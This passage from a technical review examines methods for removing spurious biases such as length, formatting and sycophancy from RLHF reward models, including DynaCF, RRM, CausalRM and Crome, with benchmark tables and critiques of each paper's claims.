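
None of these runs tests a held-out flaw. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how each model handles the biases they trained it against, but not, for example, how the model trained against jargon handles vagueness. They could have tested this with their five separately trained sets of models and five sets of test pairs with human judgments.

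### Overcorrection

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, in which training makes the models favor a feature less than people do. Before training, the models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. But in every new structure pair, the response with the list was the rejected one. Training therefore lowered the models' preference for structured versions to about 80%, and they began to reject lists that people wanted. The models already favored sycophantic responses less often than people did, and training widened the gap.

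The toy example of the padded rewrite led us to expect this, but the evidence is weak because both confidence intervals comfortably include zero. The evidence on structure is also in doubt because the appendix gives the wrong instruction for producing the less structured version of each answer. It tells GPT-4o to remove agreeable language and doesn't mention lists. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but if GPT-4o was given that instruction, both versions may have contained lists.

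If the account is right, the simplest precaution is to check first whether the model's bias matches people's, and to leave it alone if it does. A more precise one would be to penalize lists only where they are unwelcome. When Bharadwaj and colleagues prompted a model to label lists, they also asked whether the user wanted one, but they selected pairs by whether the responses contained lists and don't mention using that answer.

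Researchers had already met this problem when correcting for length. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues) reports that earlier fixes made reward models less accurate because they ignored the legitimate influence of length on what people prefer. The problem can also be hard to detect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores on a fixed set of pairs can look the same whether a fix succeeds, overcorrects or shifts the bias to another feature. It also describes a length penalty that left a language model overconfident and less accurate.

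### Separating content from length

To remove a length bias without making the model dislike long answers, a developer can use pairs of responses that are about the same length. Kim and colleagues (AAAI 2026) built more than 400,000 such pairs, counting two responses as the same length if both fell into the same one of five bands, from very short to very long. They started from 50,000 natural pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini edit the responses in two ways. Content-fixed edits change the length but keep the meaning, for instance by adding or deleting filler. Length-fixed edits change the meaning but keep the length, for instance by replacing a necessary detail with an empty phrase.

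The researchers first used edits that preserve content to test for length bias. Suppose a reward model scores a long response A above a short response B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to the length of B, giving A′. If the model scores B above A′, its preference has flipped, and length must have caused the original preference, since the content should be the same. The researchers tried several such edits for each pair and called the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flipped. By this test, 47.4% of a reference reward model's preferences were due to length.

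For each biased pair, two kinds of training example follow:

1. B beats A′. The two have similar lengths, so the model has to rank them by content.
2. A beats A″, a version of A with the same length and worse content.

Together these imply the order A″ < A′ = A < B. The second kind of example is meant to train sensitivity to flaws directly, so this method is broader than one that only removes a bias.

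The first kind has a weaker basis. The label comes from the choice a reward model made once the lengths matched, and no person checked that B is better than A′. That model may be insensitive to the remaining differences in content. Shortening A may also have cut something useful, in which case the flip was a correct response to lost content. Kim and colleagues filtered the edits with a classifier that checks whether meaning has changed. But they trained it on the edits themselves, with the type of edit requested as the correct answer, and it rejected fewer than 1% of them. Such a filter can catch occasional failures, but it would tend to accept a type of edit that regularly goes wrong.

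The researchers tested the result on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response, and on both versions of RewardBench, leaving out the Ties domain of the second.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the shorter response won | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 48.6% | 29.3% |
| Original, all parameters retrained | 49.3% | 50.6% | 27.6% |
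| Original, only small added components retrained | 24.8% | 49.7% | 28.8% |
| New reward model trained on the edited pairs | 50.8% | 48.6% | 27.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

(The paper gives the original model's RewardBench 2 average as 25.0%, but its five category scores average 29.3%.)

The original model had a severe length bias and was wrong three times out of four when people preferred the shorter response. Retraining all its parameters removed most of that bias, but the retrained model's score of 49.3% is about what a coin toss would get. Its accuracy is also near 50% in all four sections of RewardBench, having risen from 33.4% to 52.9% on Safety and fallen from 71.8% to 49.1% on Chat. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance. These benchmarks can't rule out a less favorable interpretation, that the model lost its preference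 for length and gained little ability to judge content in its place.

The toy model may explain why retraining changed almost nothing in the third row. When two responses have the same length, Δb is zero and the pair has no direct effect on the length weight. Equal-length pairs corrected that weight in the earlier example only because the model also had to keep fitting the natural pairs. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on the edited pairs alone, so a light update could leave an existing length bias unchanged. Retraining every parameter might remove the bias by overwriting much of what the model had learned.

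Results were more encouraging for the language models trained with these reward models. An evaluator compared their answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat. Adjusted for length, models trained with the two successfully repaired reward models won 36% to 37% of comparisons, against 19% with the original reward model. Without the adjustment, the gap narrowed to 31% to 33% against 28%. Training on random scores would be unlikely to produce these gains, so the repaired reward models probably retained some useful signal. The answers were also about half as long as with the original reward model. A reward model whose scores did not depend on length would not directly push a language model toward shorter answers, so the repair may have overcorrected somewhat toward brevity here too.

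### Using edits to reweight pairs

DynaCF, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses edited responses only to decide how much weight each natural pair gets. It adds no labels to the training data.

Take a natural pair and let m be its margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Rules written in advance produce K edited versions of the chosen response, for example by removing headings and bullet points, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. Let m_k be the margin when the k-th edited version replaces the original chosen response. The sensitivity score is

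$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m-m_k| \;+\; \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[m_k<0].$$

The first term is the average change in the margin. The second adds a penalty, whose size μ controls, for each edit that makes the model prefer the rejected response. The pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is then

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1-\gamma s), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,w\,\log\sigma(m),$$

with γ set to 1 in the main experiments. Suppose the margin is 1.5, and it drops to 1.1 without the bullet points and to 0.9 without the repetition. The changes are 0.4 and 0.6, so s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much as usual. A pair whose margin stays the same keeps its full weight. No weight falls below 0.1, because even a pair with a suspicious margin may contain useful information.

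The edits must not change the content, or the method will penalize the model for responding to real differences. Liu and colleagues therefore reject an edit that shares too few words with the original. The limits are stricter for mathematics and code, where the edit must also keep every number. If no edit passes, the pair keeps its full weight. Scoring the edits increases the compute needed for training by about 12%.

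The reward models were trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference pairs, and tested on RM-Bench. Accuracy on the hard pairs, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model built on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one built on Qwen3-8B. Since guessing gives 50%, the smaller model went from being misled by style to scoring no better than chance.

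Accuracy also rose on normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, from 74.4% to 78.2% for the smaller model. Style doesn't distinguish the responses in these pairs, so the model had probably become somewhat better at judging content. This makes sense if pairs that style explains had been reducing the influence of pairs that require attention to quality. The smaller model improved by 8.2 points on safety and 5.7 on chat, but by only 1.9 on mathematics and 0.8 on code, where the wrong answers tend to contain definite errors.

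When the sensitivity scores are computed turns out to matter a great deal. The next table gives RM-Bench accuracy for the smaller model.

| When DynaCF computes sensitivity | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 72.1% | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after the first 5% of training | 73.2% | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Throughout training after the first 5% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

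Computing the scores once, before training, gave worse results than making no repair. Liu and colleagues explain that an untrained reward model has not formed the preferences that the scores should measure, so the weights suppress good pairs more or less arbitrarily. Fixed scores from a slightly trained model also did harm, and accuracy rose steadily as the scores were updated more often. A pair that is misleading at one stage of training may be harmless at another, which is a reason to doubt any method that cleans a dataset only once.

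Liu and colleagues used the edited pairs for measurement and also tried training on them. The average over RM-Bench and the two RewardBench versions fell from 74.9% to 74.4% with a small weight on the extra pairs, and to 73.8% with a larger one. Both results are still above the 71.9% for ordinary training. The drop is weak evidence against augmentation in general, because other methods' pairs provide different information. Liu and colleagues pair a plainer version of the chosen response with the same rejected response, while Bharadwaj and colleagues make the rejected response worse, and Kim and colleagues match the lengths of the two responses.

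Reweighting, unlike adding pairs, cannot supply examples of a flaw that the data lacks, so DynaCF can only help if the dataset already contains some pairs that separate quality from style. In the toy example where accuracy and length rise together by the same amount in every natural pair, every pair gets the same sensitivity score and therefore the same weight. Training slows down, but the model still ends up relying equally on accuracy and length. DynaCF's rules also cover only length, formatting, verbosity and tone, so a pair that misleads the model through some other feature keeps its full weight.

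## Can a reward model learn to ignore spurious attributes that nobody has listed?

All the repairs in the previous section start from a list of features to correct, and a list can always miss something, such as a stock opening phrase that happens to be common among preferred responses. *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024; published at ICLR 2025), avoids the list by using the fact that many spurious attributes stay the same whatever the user asked. For example, a response with good advice on boiling eggs keeps its bullet points when it is paired with a question about the capital of Australia, even though the advice is now useless.

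### Pairing responses with other prompts

RRM starts from a causal graph in which the two responses can affect the preference label C by two routes. One runs through S, which measures how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt. The other runs through A, which covers differences in length, format, stock phrases and anything else that depends on the responses alone:

$$P(C \mid x, y_1, y_2) = P(C \mid S, A), \qquad S = s(x, y_1, y_2), \quad A = a(y_1, y_2).$$

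A good reward model would use S and ignore A. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary preference data may not show which of the two matters, and their proof uses the same situation as our toy example, where accuracy and length always rise together. Their remedy is to set responses against prompts they were not written for, which changes S and leaves A as it was. Three rules give the labels:

- If both responses were written for the prompt, the original label stands.
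- If only one was, that one wins, even if raters had rejected it in its original pair.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie.

Suppose the dataset contains two prompts with two responses each. The first asks for the capital of Australia, and raters preferred "**Canberra**" to "Sydney". The second asks how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk, and raters preferred "**Ten minutes**" to "Two minutes". Both preferred responses are in bold, so a reward model could rank both pairs correctly by scoring bold text higher. If all four responses are treated as answers to the first prompt, they form six pairs.

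| Pair, set against the question about Australia | Label | Result for bold type |
|---|---|---|
| **Canberra** / Sydney | Canberra wins (original label) | Wins |
| **Canberra** / **Ten minutes** | Canberra wins | Both bold |
| **Canberra** / Two minutes | Canberra wins | Wins |
| Sydney / **Ten minutes** | Sydney wins | Loses |
| Sydney / Two minutes | Sydney wins | Neither bold |
| **Ten minutes** / Two minutes | Tie | Ties |

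In the five new pairs, the response with bold type wins once, loses once and ties once, so bold type no longer predicts the label there, and nobody had to know it was a problem. The egg prompt gives six more pairs with the same pattern. The full method draws on two other examples for each prompt, which yields eight new wins and six new ties.

Liu and colleagues applied this to about 700,000 preference pairs. They trained an ordinary pairwise preference model and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept only the pairs on which its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, which left 2.4 million training pairs in total. These figures imply that the ordinary model was off by at least 0.2 on roughly a third of the new pairs it was run on.

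### Results in 2024

Both models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, and Liu and colleagues report that average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain was uneven.

| RewardBench section | Ordinary training | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |

Most of the improvement came from Chat Hard. In many of that section's pairs, the worse response follows a slightly different instruction from the user's, which is close to what RRM's new pairs train a model to notice. The Reasoning score fell, and it also fell by about two points in a smaller model with 2 billion parameters.

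The researchers then used each reward model to label data for direct preference optimization. MT-Bench scores the resulting language model's answers out of 10, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers them to answers from GPT-4. The table includes ODIN, an earlier method that separates a length score from a quality score and so requires length to be identified in advance as a spurious attribute.

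| Reward model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM gained 19 points on the adjusted measure but only 2 on the unadjusted one, so its main effect was apparently to make answers 29% shorter while the judge liked them about as much as before. It still matched or beat a method designed for length on most of these measures. The ties made little difference, probably because the new wins already balance the spurious attributes (in the example, bold type appears once in the winning answer and once in the losing one).

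Length is a well-known bias, so Liu and colleagues also planted artificial ones. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses before training. In best-of-N selection, the ordinary model favored responses that opened with this phrase, and RRM favored them much less. An experiment with bold type and an emoji gave a similar result. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the approach is effective.

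### Flaws that separate two on-topic answers

Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on the new pairs removes any effect of A on the preference. This seems too strong. Consider a reward model that scores off-topic responses 0, on-topic responses 2, and on-topic responses in bold 3. For the question about Australia, Canberra scores 3, Sydney scores 2 and both egg answers score 0. These scores fit all six labels, but the model still uses bold type to choose between on-topic answers. A model that adds up separate contributions from each attribute, like our toy model, would have to lose its preference for bold, but a neural network would not. The case for RRM therefore depends on the experiments, which suggest that real networks do largely lose this preference.

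With RRM, teaching a reward model to penalize a flaw is harder than teaching it to ignore an artifact, because every new pair contains at least one off-topic response. No new pair resembles, for example, a comparison between two answers to the same medical question that differ only in that one invents a citation. RRM can still help indirectly when the original data contains such comparisons. Once length no longer predicts the labels, the model has to rely on something else, which may be the flaw. But if invented citations never distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one in the original data, prompt-swapping won't teach the model to penalize them.

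The augmentation may even teach the model to ignore some flaws. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false whatever the prompt, so truth, like bold type, can be independent of the prompt. In the table of six pairs, every true answer is bold and every false one is plain. Across the five new pairs, true answers therefore have the same record against false ones as bold answers have against plain ones, with one win, one loss and one tie. The labels are reasonable, since a true statement about eggs doesn't answer a question about Australia, but they could teach a model that recognizes true statements to give truth less weight. This may partly explain the drop in Reasoning, because a mistake in arithmetic is usually a mistake under any prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for the smaller model. They also warn that their rules can label an unsafe response the winner or label a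 safe response and an unsafe one as tied, and they propose filtering the new pairs for safety and factual accuracy. Such filtering would require listing some attributes in advance, which RRM was meant to avoid.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that being on topic is a poor guide to which of two answers is better. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, they trained a small network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. A low reconstruction error suggests that the response fits the prompt. On 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety, this signal picked the preferred response over a stylistic rewrite of the same response 87.7% of the time. It picked the preferred response over the rejected one only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and more training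 data did not help.

Adding the signal to ordinary training still raised one model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. But Lu and colleagues had to switch it off for some pairs because a safe refusal can look less relevant to a harmful request than an answer that complies.

Recent reward models may also have little left to learn about relevance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that an unmodified Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.0% on RewardBench 2's Focus subset, which tests for on-topic answers, but 80.8% on factuality and 61.2% on precise instruction-following. Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues compare with RRM, uses unrelated prompts for only some of its pairs.

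### Splitting the representation

Another way to avoid a list is to leave the training pairs alone and change what information reaches the score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, do this with a method called CausalRM. It splits the hidden representation of a response into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512, and computes the score from the causal part only. The training loss has five terms:

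$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \text{KL}_{c} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \text{KL}_{nc} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can carry. The reconstruction term, L_rec, measures how badly the two parts together reproduce the original representation, so the model can't just discard information. L_adv is the loss of a small extra predictor that predicts the preference label from the non-causal part. The predictor is trained to lower this loss, while the minus sign means the rest of the network is trained to raise it.

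Nobody has to name a spurious attribute, but it isn't obvious why the loss would put length in the non-causal part. If preferred responses tend to be longer, length helps predict the label, so the Bradley–Terry loss trains the model to encode length in the causal part, and the adversarial term trains it to remove length from the non-causal part. Only the limit on information counteracts this, by making the model drop cues that add little. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal attributes can be recovered if the data comes from several environments, the spurious attributes vary between those environments, and the learned causal part does not. Their loss has no term that enforces the last condition.

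Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that labels from several raters can reveal the causal attributes without a list of spurious ones, assuming each rater's reward is linear in the attributes and the raters' tastes vary enough. Every rater must also care about every causal attribute, and no spurious attribute may sway them all. If all raters like long answers, length can't be distinguished from a causal attribute, and if they all overlook a flaw, no method can generally recover it from their labels. The paper's experiments use the easier case in which someone has named the spurious attribute.

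CausalRM nevertheless did well in tests. Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions to mathematical problems by length and measured how much the average normalized score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for MMD, which penalizes differences associated with a named attribute. Unlike CausalRM, ODIN and MMD were set up to correct for length specifically. The solutions in different groups were not edited versions of each other, so this is weaker evidence than counterfactual pairs would give.

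For dialogue, the researchers used the same opening phrase as Liu and colleagues, "Sure, here is the response:", as a stand-in for sycophancy. In training, they added it to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test, 30% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones had the phrase, so it gave no information about which response was preferred.

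| Reward model | Told about the phrase? | Accuracy, same data source | Accuracy, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | Yes | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD | Yes | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| InfoRM | No | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| CausalRM | No | 70.6% | 61.2% |

Without the phrase in the data, the ordinary model scored 70.6% on the same source and CausalRM 72.3%, so the phrase lowered their accuracy by 11.4 and 1.7 points. This is better than one would expect from the loss function, given how well the phrase predicted the training labels. InfoRM, which compresses the representation without splitting it, achieved about two-thirds of CausalRM's improvement over the ordinary model. Compression therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, and removing both limits on information from CausalRM cut its accuracy to 46.0%.

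Yang and colleagues also tested sensitivity to a flaw. They replaced the final answer in correct mathematical solutions with a wrong one and left the working alone. The score fell in 86.1% of cases for CausalRM and 65.0% for the ordinary model. When they put the correct answer at the end of a wrong solution, CausalRM's score rose in 86.6% of cases. Checking whether the answer matches the working could explain the first result but not the second. So a reward model can become more sensitive to a flaw without training on any edited pairs, though this flaw was not new to CausalRM because the original training pairs already contrasted correct solutions with incorrect ones.

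### Suppressing features found from examples

Some methods can also repair a finished reward model without retraining it, but they need examples of the problem. *HARVE* (2026) uses pairs of responses, one good and one that exploits the reward model in a known way, to find the directions in the hidden representation associated with the exploit. It then removes the components along those directions from the last layer's weights. If the weights are (2, 1) and the exploit's direction is (0, 1), they become (2, 0). Any causal attribute that shares the direction also loses its influence, although the paper reports that general performance held up across eight reward models.

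*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the representation as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one text. The researchers collected pairs that a reward model ranked correctly until a supposedly harmless change reversed the ranking. Some changes were paraphrases, written by GPT-4o to alter the words that most affected the scores. Others attached a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. (A reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it ends with a warning that it is unreliable, so these labels are open to dispute.)

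One repair suppresses the 200 features whose average activation rises most after the change. The other adds a learned correction to the original score,

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x, y),$$

where c is a weighted sum of the normalized features. Training pushes c to restore the right ranking on changed pairs and to stay near zero on unchanged ones. The table shows results of this correction for the Skywork model on pairs about harmlessness. Accuracy on the changed pairs was 0% before the repair, because the researchers kept only pairs whose ranking had flipped.

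| Change in the test pairs | Accuracy on changed pairs | Accuracy on unchanged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and endorsements used in training | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| New warnings and endorsements | 68.7% | 96.9% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o, as in training | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| Paraphrases by Claude | 17.8% | 96.9% |

The repair for warnings carried over fairly well to new wording, so a developer needs examples of the general kind of change, not every phrase. Repair helped much less with paraphrases, which spread small changes over many features. In another reward model, suppressing the selected features restored 35.4% of the rankings that paraphrases had reversed, only slightly more than the 34.8% restored by suppressing 200 random features. The researchers leave entirely new families of change to future work.

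## How does Crome train sensitivity to causal attributes?

The methods in the previous section mostly train a reward model to be less sensitive to spurious attributes. Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, also trains it to be more sensitive to causal ones. For each prompt, a language model lists the causal attributes that matter in a response, then rewrites existing responses to be better or worse on one attribute at a time. The researchers call this language model the oracle and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in their main experiments. The method doesn't need a list of spurious attributes, but it depends on the list of causal ones.

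### Ten edited pairs from one prompt

Crome starts from about 60,000 natural preference pairs from UltraFeedback. In one pair, the prompt asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Both responses give a table with greenhouse gas emissions and changes in land use. The chosen response explains how each cause warms the planet, while the rejected one explains less and ends by referring to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

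The oracle reads the prompt and both responses and names five attributes, with importance scores that add up to 1. For each attribute, it lists five concrete things that would raise or lower it. For example, a reference to a source the reader can't see lowers clarity. The oracle then uses these lists to write, for each attribute, a version of the chosen response that is worse on that attribute and a version of the rejected response that is better on it. It is instructed to leave everything else unchanged.

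| Attribute (importance) | Chosen response made worse | Rejected response made better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0.30) | Claims that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter | Explains the greenhouse effect |
| Completeness (0.25) | Leaves the description of each cause empty | Adds an example and notes that there are other causes |
| Clarity (0.20) | Drops the sentences on how each cause leads to warming | Explains the word "albedo" |
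| Format (0.15) | Turns the table into running text | Adds an introductory sentence |
| Conciseness (0.10) | Adds padding and repetition | Removes the table's header row |

Format is on this list because the user asked for a table. It would be a spurious attribute for many other prompts, and Crome can treat it differently there because it uses a new list for each prompt.

Each edit produces one training pair. The original chosen response ranks above its worse version, and the better version of the rejected response ranks above the original rejected response. The importance scores don't enter the loss, so a conciseness pair counts as much as an accuracy pair, even though the oracle rated accuracy three times as important.

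A language model, given a further prompt, checks whether each edit noticeably changed its attribute and nothing else. Nine of these ten edits passed. The more concise version, which had lost the header row, failed. But the check isn't very strict. The padded version passed even though its padding contradicts the rest of the answer. It first explains that cleared land reflects less sunlight, then says that the sunlight "is reflected back" once the trees are gone.

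### Ties on an unrelated question

Editing a causal attribute can also change spurious ones. A clearer explanation is often longer, so training on a pair of answers that differ in clarity may also teach the model to prefer length. To counter this, Crome takes two answers to the same question, either original or edited, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. One example from Srivastava and colleagues pairs two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher, with a question about RS232 and RS485, two standards for sending data between devices. Neither answer addresses the new question, so neither should score higher, even if it is longer or better organized.

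These ties leave the same loophole as RRM's new pairs. According to the researchers, the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant to the question, but a model that learned exactly this would still favor bullet points among relevant answers. Unlike RRM, Crome also adds pairs of on-topic answers that are meant to differ in a single flaw.

### Filtering and the combined loss

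For each natural pair, the process generates about ten edited pairs and ten ties. (The 2025 version of the paper reports one tie instead of ten.) After checking and filtering, the training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original data, so roughly one in eight of the generated pairs is kept.

As in RRM, the filter drops a pair if an ordinary reward model's predicted probability is within 0.2 of the target, which is 1 for a labeled winner and 0.5 for a tie. The probabilities in this table are made up.

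| Generated pair | Target | Ordinary model's probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pair whose flaw the model already notices | 1 | 0.90 | No |
| Edited pair whose flaw the model misses | 1 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Tie with nearly equal scores | 0.5 | 0.60 | No |
| Tie in which the model favors one answer | 0.5 | 0.80 | Yes |

The filter concentrates training on what the ordinary model gets wrong, but it can also concentrate labeling errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edited pairs have the wrong label, and the ordinary model judges all 50 correctly. The filter keeps all 50 because the model disagrees with their labels. If the model is already close to the label on 80% of the other 950 pairs, the filter drops those and keeps the remaining 190. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 21%, so the earlier check on each edit matters a good deal.

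Training minimizes the sum of the two losses introduced earlier:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{natural, edited}}\log\sigma(G)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}(G).$$

As before, G is the score gap, and λ sets the weight of the ties. It was 1 in the experiments. (The paper prints a minus sign before λ, which would reward the model for widening the gap in a tie. The surrounding text makes clear that this is a misprint.)

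Suppose the gap is 0.2 on an edited pair and 1.0 on a tie. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap is 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.45 for the edited pair and ½ tanh(0.5) = 0.23 for the tie. The gradient can approach 1 for an edited pair that the model ranks wrongly but never exceeds 0.5 for a tie, so a badly misjudged edited pair has more influence on training than a badly misjudged tie.

Srivastava and colleagues trained both ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models and pairwise models.

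### Results on RewardBench

The main comparison uses Gemma-2-9B-IT as the starting model, and each figure is an average over three training runs. The plain model was trained only on the natural pairs.

| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, plain | 81.22% | 97.90% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.54% | 97.12% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% |
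| Pairwise, Crome | 87.84% | 97.54% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 79.14% | 97.26% | 58.85% | 69.30% | 91.17% |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 83.46% | 97.21% | 69.15% | 73.13% | 94.35% |
| Bradley–Terry, Crome | 85.46% | 96.28% | 65.83% | 84.05% | 95.70% |

Crome's average is 5.3 points higher than RRM's in the pairwise setting and 2.0 points higher in the Bradley–Terry setting. Crome's pairwise average had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points across training runs, so chance variation between runs alone does not explain these differences.

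Crome scored slightly below the plain model on Chat in both settings, and its Bradley–Terry version scored 3.3 points below RRM on Chat Hard. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other starting models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, for a total of six comparisons with RRM. Crome scored higher than RRM on Safety and Reasoning in all six, but lower on Chat in five and lower on Chat Hard in three. Most of the drops on Chat were only a point or two. The drops on Chat Hard make sense because RRM's own training helps most in that category.

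The Safety gain is the largest in the main comparison and the hardest to explain. The researchers checked whether the oracle's edits had made refusals more common. On dangerous prompts, 21.3% of the improved versions of rejected responses were refusals, compared with 17.2% of the original chosen responses. They think this supports the safety results, but the standard deviations are 13.3 and 9.5 points, so the difference may well be due to chance. The appendix also labels its prompt for worsening responses "Non-Safety" and gives no counterpart for dangerous questions, so it is unclear how Crome made the edits most relevant to this category.

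A second experiment suggests that much of the gain came from filling a gap in UltraFeedback. With 20,000 prompts from the Skywork collection, the plain model already scored 88.7% on Safety. RRM raised this to 90.1% and Crome to 91.4%. Across the four categories, Crome averaged 90.4% and RRM 88.6%, a much smaller lead than the 5.3 points above.

On natural pairs held out from UltraFeedback, Crome scored 74.0%, slightly below the other pairwise models (74.6% for the plain model and 75.2% for RRM). We would expect roughly this result if Crome had stopped using a spurious attribute that still predicts the labels in that dataset.

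Srivastava and colleagues also selected RewardBench pairs in which the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. The plain model ranked 63.5% of these correctly, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. They present this large improvement as evidence that Crome relies on content more than length. But conciseness was one of the five attributes in the global warming example, and it appears in three of the ten other lists by Gemini that the paper prints, so some of the training pairs trained the model directly to penalize padding.

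Another control shows that the choice of attributes matters. The researchers replaced the oracle's lists of causal attributes with five fixed attributes that are usually spurious, including emoji, length and active or passive voice. RewardBench accuracy was substantially lower than with the causal lists, so the improvement doesn't come simply from adding many responses written by Gemini.

### Comparison at equal cost

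Crome pays for a language model to write its edits, while RRM only rearranges existing responses. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that writing 600,000 edited responses cost about $120 and that training RRM cost about $300. To make up for the added cost of the edits, they gave RRM 25% or 50% more data. They also trained Crome on less data.

| Pairwise model | Training pairs | RewardBench average |
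|---|---|---|
| RRM | about 230,000 | 82.53% |
| RRM, 25% more | about 288,000 | 82.76% |
| RRM, 50% more | about 345,000 | 82.55% |
| Crome | about 230,000 | 87.93% |
| Crome, reduced | about 184,000 | 85.81% |
| Crome, reduced further | about 153,000 | 85.95% |

The extra data made almost no difference to RRM. Crome lost about two points when its data was cut, but it was still more than three points ahead of RRM with a third less data, so the amount of data can't explain Crome's lead.

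The cost estimate is less certain because it seems to count only the text of the edited responses. For each natural pair, the oracle also has to list the five attributes and what affects each one, and read the prompt and response before every edit. Ten further calls check the results. The true cost could be well above $120, although RRM's scores give no reason to think that even more data of the same kind would help RRM.

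A more important limitation is that both methods get a similar budget, but only Crome gets help from Gemini. A third condition could have used the $120 to have Gemini write and compare ordinary new responses, without editing named attributes. That would separate the value of the edits from the value of a strong model's judgment. The researchers report that Crome outscores Gemini, its oracle, on RewardBench, which is some evidence that it isn't just copying Gemini's preferences.

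### How much the neutral pairs contribute

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether ties on unrelated questions were the best choice by comparing them with two kinds of neutral pair that keep the original question. One pairs an answer with a paraphrase of itself. The other uses a rejected answer rewritten to match the chosen answer's content but keep its own style. They also tried training on causal edits with no neutral pairs, and mixing ties on unrelated questions with matched rewrites. The table gives each pairwise model's lead over RRM in percentage points.

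| Neutral pairs added to the causal edits | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| Matched content | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated question and matched content | +4.6 | +11.3 |

Only the mixture of neutral pairs did better than causal edits alone on both benchmarks, so the researchers' figures don't support their summary that every kind of neutral pair did better. On RewardBench, paraphrases and matched content scored 0.2 and 0.1 points lower than no neutral pairs, though these gaps are too small to mean much. On reWordBench, which tests whether harmless changes disrupt a model's rankings, ties on unrelated questions scored 1.1 points lower.

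The RewardBench categories show where the ties on unrelated questions helped. These figures are again leads over RRM.

| Neutral pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 |
| Unrelated question | +0.6 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 |
| Paraphrase | +0.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 |
| Matched content | +0.6 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 |
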